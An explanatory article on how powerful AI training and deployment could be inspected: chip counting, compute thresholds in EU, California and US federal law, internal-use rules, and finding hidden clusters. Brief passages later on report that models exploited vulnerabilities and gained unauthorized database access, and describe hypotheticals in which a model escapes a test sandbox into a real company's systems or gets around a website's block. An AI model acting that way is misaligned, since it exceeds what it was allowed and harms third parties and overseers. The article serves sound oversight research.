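# Inspecting Powerful AI: How Training and Deployment Could Be Checked, and What Inspection Does to Competition

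## What an inspection regime for AI is

An inspection regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules that lets outsiders check where large AI computers are, what their operators use them for, and whether an identifiable party takes responsibility for the powerful models that run on them. The outsiders can be a regulator, a licensed private firm, an international agency or a rival government. Researchers mostly call the subject "AI verification". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed to.

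Interest in inspecting AI comes from a lack of trust between competitors. Several companies or states might each prefer to test a dangerous model for longer, or not to build it at all, but any that waits while the others carry on falls behind. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that competitors may have no way to find out whether the others are being equally careful. An inspection regime would let each competitor check on the others.

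### Compute, training and weights

An AI model has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Algorithms are the code that determines how the model learns. Compute means both computing power and the chips that supply it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) likens compute to an engine and data to its fuel. For the largest models, operators install thousands of specialized AI chips in data centers, which are buildings with heavy power supply and cooling, and connect the chips into a cluster that works as a single system.

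Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer's software runs data through the model and adjusts its internal parameters, the weights, a little each time. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training for a particular purpose, adjusts them further. The size of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a run of that size takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The 2024 figure is already old, because the compute that frontier training needs had roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists.

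Running a finished model to produce outputs is called inference. Inference for a popular model takes many chips, but running a single copy takes far fewer. The model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Shavit warned that such copies can spread undetected and run on consumer hardware. An inspector therefore has a much better chance of stopping a forbidden model before or during training than afterwards.

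### Why inspectors start with the computers

Chips are easier to inspect than data and algorithms because they are physical objects. Anyone who holds data or algorithms can copy them easily, and no inspector can establish that there isn't another copy somewhere. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why hardware is easier to control. Large AI computers are detectable because they fill big sites and draw a lot of power. They are excludable, meaning that an owner or government can physically keep someone away from them. Their output is quantifiable, and very few companies can make the chips.

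TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*) and dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Because production is so concentrated, inspectors at a handful of factories could in principle count every new AI chip before it reaches a customer.

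Every data center needs electricity, but Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips because electricity has so many other uses. They also prefer chips to algorithms and data, which take up so little space that searching for them would be more intrusive.

Still, chips are only relatively easy to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organization that catalogs data centers from permits, company documents and satellite images, had identified the facilities that house just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, however. Finding a data center also reveals little about what it is used for. Shavit observed that training a model for crime takes the same hardware as training one for public benefit, and that the two differ at most in code and data.

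Inspection would not cover small computations. Shavit deliberately excluded personal computers from the proposal, since policing them would mean surveillance of ordinary citizens, and Baker and colleagues cover only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. The threshold will change, because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware a given capability requires.

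### The parts of a regime

A working regime has four parts: declaration, access, checking and consequence.

In a declaration, an operator or state reports what it has and what it does. Baker and colleagues propose that organizations declare the large clusters they own and the work they run on them, including training code and weights, through technology that keeps the contents confidential. Others have to take an untested declaration on trust, so the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight.

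Access is the right to inspect a building, read a log or question an engineer. States define this right in detail under nuclear safeguards, the system the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* lists ad hoc, routine and special inspections, and each state negotiates their scope, frequency and intensity with the agency. A proposal for AI, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), goes further. Organizations with a significant risk of conducting banned research would declare themselves, and some would then host full-time auditors.

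Inspectors compare a party's declaration with evidence that the party cannot easily falsify, such as the inspectors' own count of the chips or a repeat of a declared computation. If the two disagree, someone other than the inspector usually decides what happens next. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA establishes whether a state complies and refers apparent violations to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Inspectors do not always need to find the forbidden thing itself. In nuclear practice, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation.

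Checking goes by several names, which writers do not always keep apart. It helps to ask what the checker looks at:

| Activity | What it looks at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A place and the equipment in it | Visiting a data center to count chips and look for tampering |
| Audit | Records and claims about past activity | Rerunning part of a declared training run to see whether the result matches |
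| Evaluation | A model | Testing whether it can help someone build a weapon |
| Monitoring | An activity while it goes on | Cameras, power meters or network taps that stay in place |

An inspection regime can use all of these, and they depend on one another. Good test results mean little unless an auditor can show that the developer deploys the same model the evaluators tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats this as a separate problem from the quality of the tests, and that quality is also in doubt. In 2026 Scher and Thiergart's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in its *Summary* of their work that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Baker and colleagues point out that testing only the products a company sells misses uses the public never sees, including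 internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work.

### Completeness and correctness

A declaration can fail by being incorrect or incomplete. It is correct if the operator uses the declared chips and sites as declared, and complete if it includes all relevant chips and sites. The terms come from nuclear safeguards, where a correct declaration accurately describes the types, quantities and locations of a state's declared material, and a complete one covers all the material the state had to declare.

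Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq were checking the correctness of an incomplete declaration. The IAEA visited the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year, and its knowledge of the country was limited to those visits, according to Thome (1992), a member of the team that inspected Iraq after the war. Once the Security Council had given inspectors the power to enter suspect locations at short notice, they uncovered an extensive undeclared weapons program. The IAEA later acknowledged that Iraq had carried out most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that safeguards must verify that declarations are both correct and complete, and in 1997 it approved an additional protocol that requires states that accept it to provide more information and wider access.

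A company could declare the true size of a data center and then secretly train a forbidden AI model there, which is a failure of correctness. Or it could accurately report every job in that data center but own a second one that nobody else knows about, and even perfect records from the first site would give no evidence about the second.

Baker and colleagues draw from this the practical rule that a regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a rational cheater will choose the route with the least risk of discovery. If *p* is the chance of detecting misuse of declared chips and *q* is the chance of detecting hidden ones, the chance of catching a well-informed cheater is roughly the smaller of the two. With *p* at 95% and *q* at 30%, it is about 30%, and raising *p* to 99% barely changes that. The rule is approximate because it ignores cheaters who spread a violation thinly over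 both routes or who take the riskier route because it is much cheaper.

### Voluntary schemes, domestic law and treaties

Inspection regimes exist, or could exist, at three levels. The levels differ in who can compel access and in how capable a cheater the inspectors must expect.

In a voluntary scheme, a company agrees to let outsiders inspect it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the organization OpenMined that used security features built into chips to run confidential safety evaluations. Such arrangements need no new law and are a good way to try out methods, but a company with something to hide can decline, and one that has agreed can later withdraw. Baker and colleagues cite leading AI companies that fell short of their own commitments to invest in safety.

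Under domestic law, a government can require companies to keep records and can fine or prosecute those that break the rules. Enforcement is also easier than under a treaty, since companies tend to be less willing than states to break laws, and MIRI considers some of the methods a treaty would need to be overkill for domestic regulation. But a national law gives a government no assurance about laboratories in another country. Scher and Thiergart allow that this might not matter for a while if the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security for model weights, because it could then control frontier development through domestic regulation alone.

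Under a treaty, inspectors check states, which can use their intelligence services to cheat and their sovereignty to keep inspectors out. Treaty proposals therefore give inspectors strong powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by MIRI researchers, provides for continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters. If inspectors could not get sufficient assurance, operators would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors would continue to verify that it was off.

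Inspection at one level can lead to inspection at another. A government that signs a treaty needs domestic law to make its own companies comply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents checks on exported chips, which a country can justify on national security grounds, as a chance to test mechanisms for later agreements.

### How the idea took shape

Hwang drew attention to the role of computing power in AI governance in 2018, and in March 2023 Shavit proposed a way to use it to monitor training. The design has three parts. First, software built into each chip occasionally saves a trace of the weights held in the chip's memory. Second, the developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data and intermediate weights. Inspectors then take a random sample of chips and check whether the training described in the transcript would have produced the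 traces saved on them. Third, governments track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can build up an uncounted stock. Shavit presented this as a set of open problems and conceded that many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether states had ever accepted anything comparable to an inspection regime for AI. The strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. That record is encouraging but thin, since it includes at most a few known attempts to cheat and would omit any violation that nobody discovered. Baker's more useful finding is probably that all the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones, which suggests starting with a limited regime for AI that has the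 authority to expand.

The surveys of 2024 and 2025 set out the available methods. Wasil and colleagues sorted ten of them by the cooperation they require:

- **National technical means** need little or no consent from the country under suspicion. They are remote sensing (satellite images, for example), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **Access-dependent methods** need that country to admit inspectors to its data centers, chip factories or AI developers.
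- **Hardware-dependent methods** need rules about the chips themselves, so that chips report their location or any unauthorized use.

The grouping helps compare political difficulty with technical promise. A state can start on the first group alone, but a determined adversary can evade those methods by building underground or buying through shell companies. Hardware-dependent methods could reveal much more, but they need the most development. Later in 2024, Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, but that physical inspections could begin immediately and more access can often make up for missing technology.

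In July 2025 a large group led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years of serious effort, though not yet. They reached this view under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could split training across many small sites with little loss. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited verification even after five years. Baker and colleagues, writing the same month, described six largely independent layers of checks, from chip features to staff interviews, and cautioned that the technical layers could probably be circumvented until much more research was done. Experts disagree widely about these layers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for hardware-based checks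 between rival states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

In 2026, researchers have moved towards designing specific devices and looking for the point at which an inspection regime would fail. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computers to be the first part to fail as violations require less compute.

As of December 2026, voluntary schemes give some outside evaluators access to developers' models, on terms the developers have accepted. Several jurisdictions, including the European Union and China, have binding rules on matters such as transparency, testing or acceptable uses (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). No treaty yet sends inspectors into AI data centers, but Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals, and seven include on-site inspectors.

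## Deciding which training runs and deployments to inspect

Inspectors cannot examine every computation, so a regulator needs a trigger, a rule that picks out the training runs and deployments worth examining. Selecting the most powerful models would be a poor trigger, because developers release more powerful models every few months as a normal part of business. A regulator that treated each improvement as a threat would spend most of its effort on companies doing nothing wrong.

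### More capable or unaccountable

An unaccountable deployment is the use of a powerful model for which no identified party has declared the use, assessed the risk and let outsiders check. To find one, a regulator checks whether there is a named company on a register, a written risk assessment that covers the present use, and a report by an outsider who had enough access to disagree. Benchmark scores don't help with this, because a model can do harder tasks or make fewer mistakes than its predecessor whether or not anyone is accountable for its use.

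The present use is the easiest part to get wrong. A developer might assess a model as a public chatbot and later use copies of it for the company's own AI research, with permission to run code and nobody reading most of the results. The weights and test scores are the same, but the old assessment no longer covers what the model is doing.

An accountable deployment can still be dangerous. A developer may declare a model and assess it honestly, and outside experts may agree that nobody should use it. A regulator therefore needs to be able to restrict a model either for high risk or for lack of accountability.

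### Thresholds in three laws and bills

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute as the trigger for regulation, sometimes together with the developer's size. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text of the EU's AI Act as of 27 July 2026, has the lowest threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators presume that a model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

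California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its duties fall only on companies that also exceed a revenue threshold (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill with sponsors from both parties. It was referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) record. The compute figure is garbled in the bill's printed text, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms that it is 10²⁶.

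| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Does the developer's fine-tuning count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer tiers | None in Article 51 | Large: revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Large: over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending. Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending |
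| Who can change the compute figure | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, upward only |

Under the FRONTIER Act, every company that trains a frontier model would publish basic facts when it releases the model and report serious incidents. Large developers would also register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body that judges whether the plan is good enough.

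### What 10²⁶ FLOP means in chips

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that an inspector can use as well as a developer:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the run achieves. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If a run achieves about 40% of that, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the rest is short:

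- One chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day.
- A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.
- That is 29 days on 100,000 chips, 290 days on 10,000 chips, or almost eight years on 1,000.

Inspectors who have counted the chips at a site can rule out some violations before they look at any code. They can't calculate the exact training compute from the chip count, because utilization varies and newer chips are faster. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold.

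The total also depends on what counts as training. If a developer generates 100 private text samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. In distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model to imitate an existing "parent" model, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. This omission is large because much of the smaller model's ability may come from a parent that took far more compute to train.

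### How better algorithms wear a threshold down

Even a perfectly measured threshold goes out of date. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* gives a doubling time of about 16 months for algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/16) after *t* months. After four years that is 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth as much, and after about 53 months it falls below the EU's threshold too. If efficiency doubled every eight months instead, these times would halve. The true rate is uncertain and probably differs between capabilities, but at any positive rate, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold.

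Companies keep buying more compute. If frontier training compute keeps doubling about every six months, a threshold set at the frontier will be a sixteenth of the frontier two years later, and companies well behind the leaders will be crossing it. This has happened to the EU threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities.

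Raising the compute threshold exempts more ordinary models from scrutiny, but also more of the dangerous models that were trained efficiently. Lowering it does the reverse. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. If they found that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could help someone build a biological weapon, they would have to ask Congress for a lower threshold. I think this is the bill's most serious drafting choice on scope, because it prepares for cheaper computing but not for better algorithms.

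Legislators have reasons to keep using compute anyway. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three counts, while the alternatives do worse on at least one.

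### Developer size, tested capability and kind of use

Thresholds based on revenue or spending are easy to check from a company's accounts, and they exempt university groups and start-ups. But they measure the company rather than the model. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so a company could complete seven such runs in three years without reaching the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending floor.

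The revenue floors also leave a gap, because a developer counts as large under the bill only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending figure. A laboratory that raised $10 billion from investors, sold nothing and kept its models for its own research would have little or no revenue, so it would escape the duties to register and to report on internal use. SB 53's $500 million revenue test has the same effect. Both texts count affiliates together, which stops a rich parent company from avoiding the rules through a small subsidiary, but an independent laboratory with little revenue would still be exempt.

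Tested capability is the criterion closest to what a regulator cares about. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US agencies define hazard levels for AI covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and require stronger safeguards at each higher level, as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Such a scale could include small models that fall below compute thresholds. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In late 2025 its models fell below California's threshold, but US government testers found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

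Nobody can test a model before it exists, and tests can be wrong in both directions. A model may pass a written virology exam and be useless in a laboratory, or fail a test because the testers did not know how to draw out its abilities. The standard can also move, because the Commission reads "high-impact capabilities" as matching those of the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore drop out of the category when competitors overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before. A regulator concerned with weapons needs fixed levels of danger.

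Under a trigger based on use, inspectors would examine models that do things such as control a power grid, act on the internet without supervision or automate AI research. This can cover an average model in a dangerous role while exempting a powerful model in a harmless role. However, use is the hardest of the four to see from outside, and an operator can change it within hours without buying more chips.

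### Watching by size, restricting by risk

A regulator can combine triggers. It can use size to decide whom to watch, through registration, risk reports and access for outsiders. It can then use risk or missing accountability to decide whom to restrict, by stopping or limiting a training run or a use of a model.

Suppose that 60 models a year cross a compute threshold and that three are too dangerous to use. Restricting every model above the threshold would block 57 acceptable ones. Under a two-step rule, the regulator would monitor all 60 but restrict only those that assessors found too dangerous. If assessors wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable models, the regulator would block about three of them instead of all 57. Developers would still need a way to contest a finding.

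The second step cannot catch a dangerous model that never enters the first step. A regime therefore needs another way to identify such models, through test results, incident reports or whistleblowers. In the EU, for example, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

EU practice also usefully separates the two steps. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards make the model harmless. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards are a reason not to restrict a model, but regulators have to keep monitoring the model to know that the safeguards work.

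The FRONTIER Act comes close to this design. It uses compute and money to determine who reports, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It deals with missing accountability separately, by forbidding large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement.

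### The case for narrow triggers

Critics object that broad triggers penalize ordinary progress. Companies use more compute each year to make better products, so a low threshold eventually covers companies that are only keeping up. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

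California's legislators accepted much of this argument. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, and narrowed the bill to exclude models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

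The objection is strong where crossing a threshold brings heavy duties at once, as in the EU, and much weaker where it requires only a short registration form. Monitoring can also become a restriction if a developer has to wait for an overworked assessor before releasing anything. A regulator can meet most of the objection by starting with light duties and adding more as evidence of risk grows, though the burden on small firms needs separate treatment. A narrow law can also miss dangerous models. The California legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

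### Development, deployment and internal use

A regime also has to decide at what stages of a model's life to require inspection. The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes internal deployment, which the bill calls "internal use", and lending the model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation.

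Because of this separation, deployment and internal use carry different duties. A developer that deploys a model has to publish a transparency report. For internal use, a large developer would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model itself, and normally send the government a summary of the risks every three months. IVO assessments would cover both release and internal use. The government could suspend development, deployment or internal use separately, so it could in principle allow a public chatbot but forbid the company to use the same model to run its research.

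The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, which still leaves a gap. Read literally, that definition would not cover a company that moved a model from answering staff questions to designing its successor, because no third party would have received anything. Yet Ziosi singles out the full automation of AI research as a challenge California will have to meet, since it could set off very rapid self-improvement.

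SB 53 likewise requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. EU rules cover only some internal use. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the Union. A model that only did research inside its developer would probably not be covered.

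### Whether release is too late

Inspectors who wait for a release may miss harm that has already happened. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses that the public doesn't see. According to Ziosi, models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases.

Suppose a developer tests the hacking skills of an unreleased model. The testers tell the model it is in a simulation, but someone has left the test computers connected to the internet, and the model breaks into a real company's systems.

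Something similar could happen in internal use. An employee might ask the model to collect information from a website that blocks automated visitors, and the model might get around the block instead of stopping.

The objection is right that inspecting only releases would miss both the test and the internal use. But inspecting only the model, even earlier, might not prevent the break-in either, because the test setup was partly at fault. Inspectors would also have to check whether the test computers were really cut off from the internet. At least one legislator has drawn a similar conclusion. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the bill after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

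Whether a break-in like this one must be reported also depends on how the reporting rule is worded. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which such a break-in might well not do. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so a regulator could argue that a break-in during a test qualifies.

Developers can give notice of a model long before they release it. Because they allocate compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. An inspector then knows which runs to follow while there is still time to check the security of the weights and the plans for testing.

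### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases show how the two steps work. Assume that the larger model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Case | Does size bring it in? | Does anyone answer for it? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model, declared and assessed, with outside checks | Yes | Yes | Watch it, and restrict it only if the assessment finds unacceptable risk |
| The same model, used internally without assessment | Yes | No | Restrict that use until someone has assessed it |
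| A small model with a dangerous capability | No | Often not | Bring it in through tests or reports, then restrict it according to risk |
| An open-weight model that a third party has modified | The original, yes; the modification, usually not | Not for the modified version | Assess likely modifications before the weights are public, and hold the modifier responsible for serious changes |

A developer should not face a restriction just because its larger declared model is more capable than last year's. If the developer deploys the same weights internally without an assessment, every capability test will give the same result as before, so the regulator can detect the problem only by noticing that the assessment is missing.

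Small but dangerous models are the hardest for American law to reach. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that gives real help with making a pathogen would fall below all three compute thresholds. The EU could still designate it if it were general enough to count as a general-purpose model. The US government would have to rely on other laws, because even the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers apply only to frontier models.

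Responsibility for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is split between its developer and anyone who modifies it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier normally becomes responsible as a provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute. If someone uses 10²² FLOP, about ten days on 29 chips, to strip the safeguards from a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, they have used only a ten-thousandth of the original compute. But the one-third rule is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a regulator could still act if it could find the modifier.

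SB 53 counts someone as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP themselves, so someone who modifies a released model with less compute would have no obligations under it. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could extend to modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Release is therefore the last good time to inspect an open-weight model. The bill reflects this by listing the release of weights as a substantial modification that calls for a new risk assessment, which would need to cover what the model can do after strangers retrain it.

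## Finding the computers

Before inspectors can check a training run, they have to know where the computers are. This is the completeness problem: is any large group of chips missing from the declarations? On paper it is a subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed

The first number can come from factories, the second from registers, and the third from inspectors who watch old chips being destroyed. But nobody kept this count for the millions of chips already sold, so inspectors would also have to search for them.

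### How small a cluster matters

Smaller clusters are harder to find, so a regime has to decide how small a cluster is worth looking for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the strictest limit, allowing no more than 16 H100-equivalents in any unmonitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

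The draft assumes that training uses fast 8-bit arithmetic at half of the chip's peak speed, which gives about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second per chip. A 16-chip cluster would then need:

- **For 10²⁴ FLOP**, the draft's cap on training: 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years.
- **For 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP**, about the size of the largest training runs when MIRI published the draft: 500 times as long, or 1,000 years.

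At the more cautious 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second used earlier for 16-bit arithmetic, the answers are five years and 2,500 years. Larger clusters are much faster:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Can satellites find it? | When the draft expects to have registered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 58 days | Yes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 1.6 years | Yes | Day 1 |
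| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | Sometimes | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 160 years | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years | No | Year 2 |

The last column is more realistic than the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the limit.

### Training spread over many sites

A cluster that would need 1,000 years to finish a training run could still matter, because a developer could use many of them at once. Chips in a normal training run exchange data constantly, so developers put them in one building. With newer methods, separate sites can work independently and combine their results occasionally.

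Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated whether a developer could train a large model within two years using only sites of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer. The simulation indicates that this is possible, and that the hardware would cost under $2 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

The last figure is the least certain, because Rahman had to extrapolate a long way from the largest published run of this kind, which used less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, used a modified version of the simulator with easier assumptions and found that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need far fewer sites, which would make it much cheaper. But Rahman estimates that a dispersed run of that size would produce a model no better than an efficient single-site run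 of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Rahman concludes that rules based only on finding big clusters have a serious gap, but that regulators could largely close it by combining a chip registry, whistleblower programs, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, as well as their speed, would also help. Rahman estimates that a memory limit would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The draft agreement's definition of a cluster includes such a limit.

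### Sales and customs records

Inspectors would probably start with customs records and the sales records of chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors. They could compare these with the declarations and ask buyers about any differences.

Tracing chips to their owners already works fairly well for big buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The draft agreement rates sales records as very useful to a government searching its own territory for clusters of 1,000 chips or more, but unreliable for clusters of 100 or fewer.

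A sales record also identifies the buyer but not where the chips are, and it goes out of date when the buyer resells them. Smuggling shows why this matters. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so sellers already have a legal reason to check their customers. Yet the draft agreement estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a tenfold range that shows how uncertain the total is. At the speed the draft assumes, even 100,000 H100s connected in one cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days.

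On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about this to the US Senate Banking Committee. Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

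A company can follow the rules on sales and still lose track of its chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone. Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Huang had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, but Nvidia is still investigating press reports of possible diversion. If Nvidia cannot determine where one customer's chips went, an inspector with the same invoices is unlikely to do better.

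Counting chips would not deal with every concern raised at the hearing. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could be where the records put them, so a count would not reveal the remote use.

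### Registering chips and sites

A single register would replace scattered invoices. Under the draft agreement, each state would list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the limit, and update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips, and states would give 14 days' notice of a move so that inspectors could watch. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners could not write off good chips as scrap.

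Registration works best for new chips, which inspectors could record at the factory and follow to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if this worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because the number of hidden chips could no longer grow.

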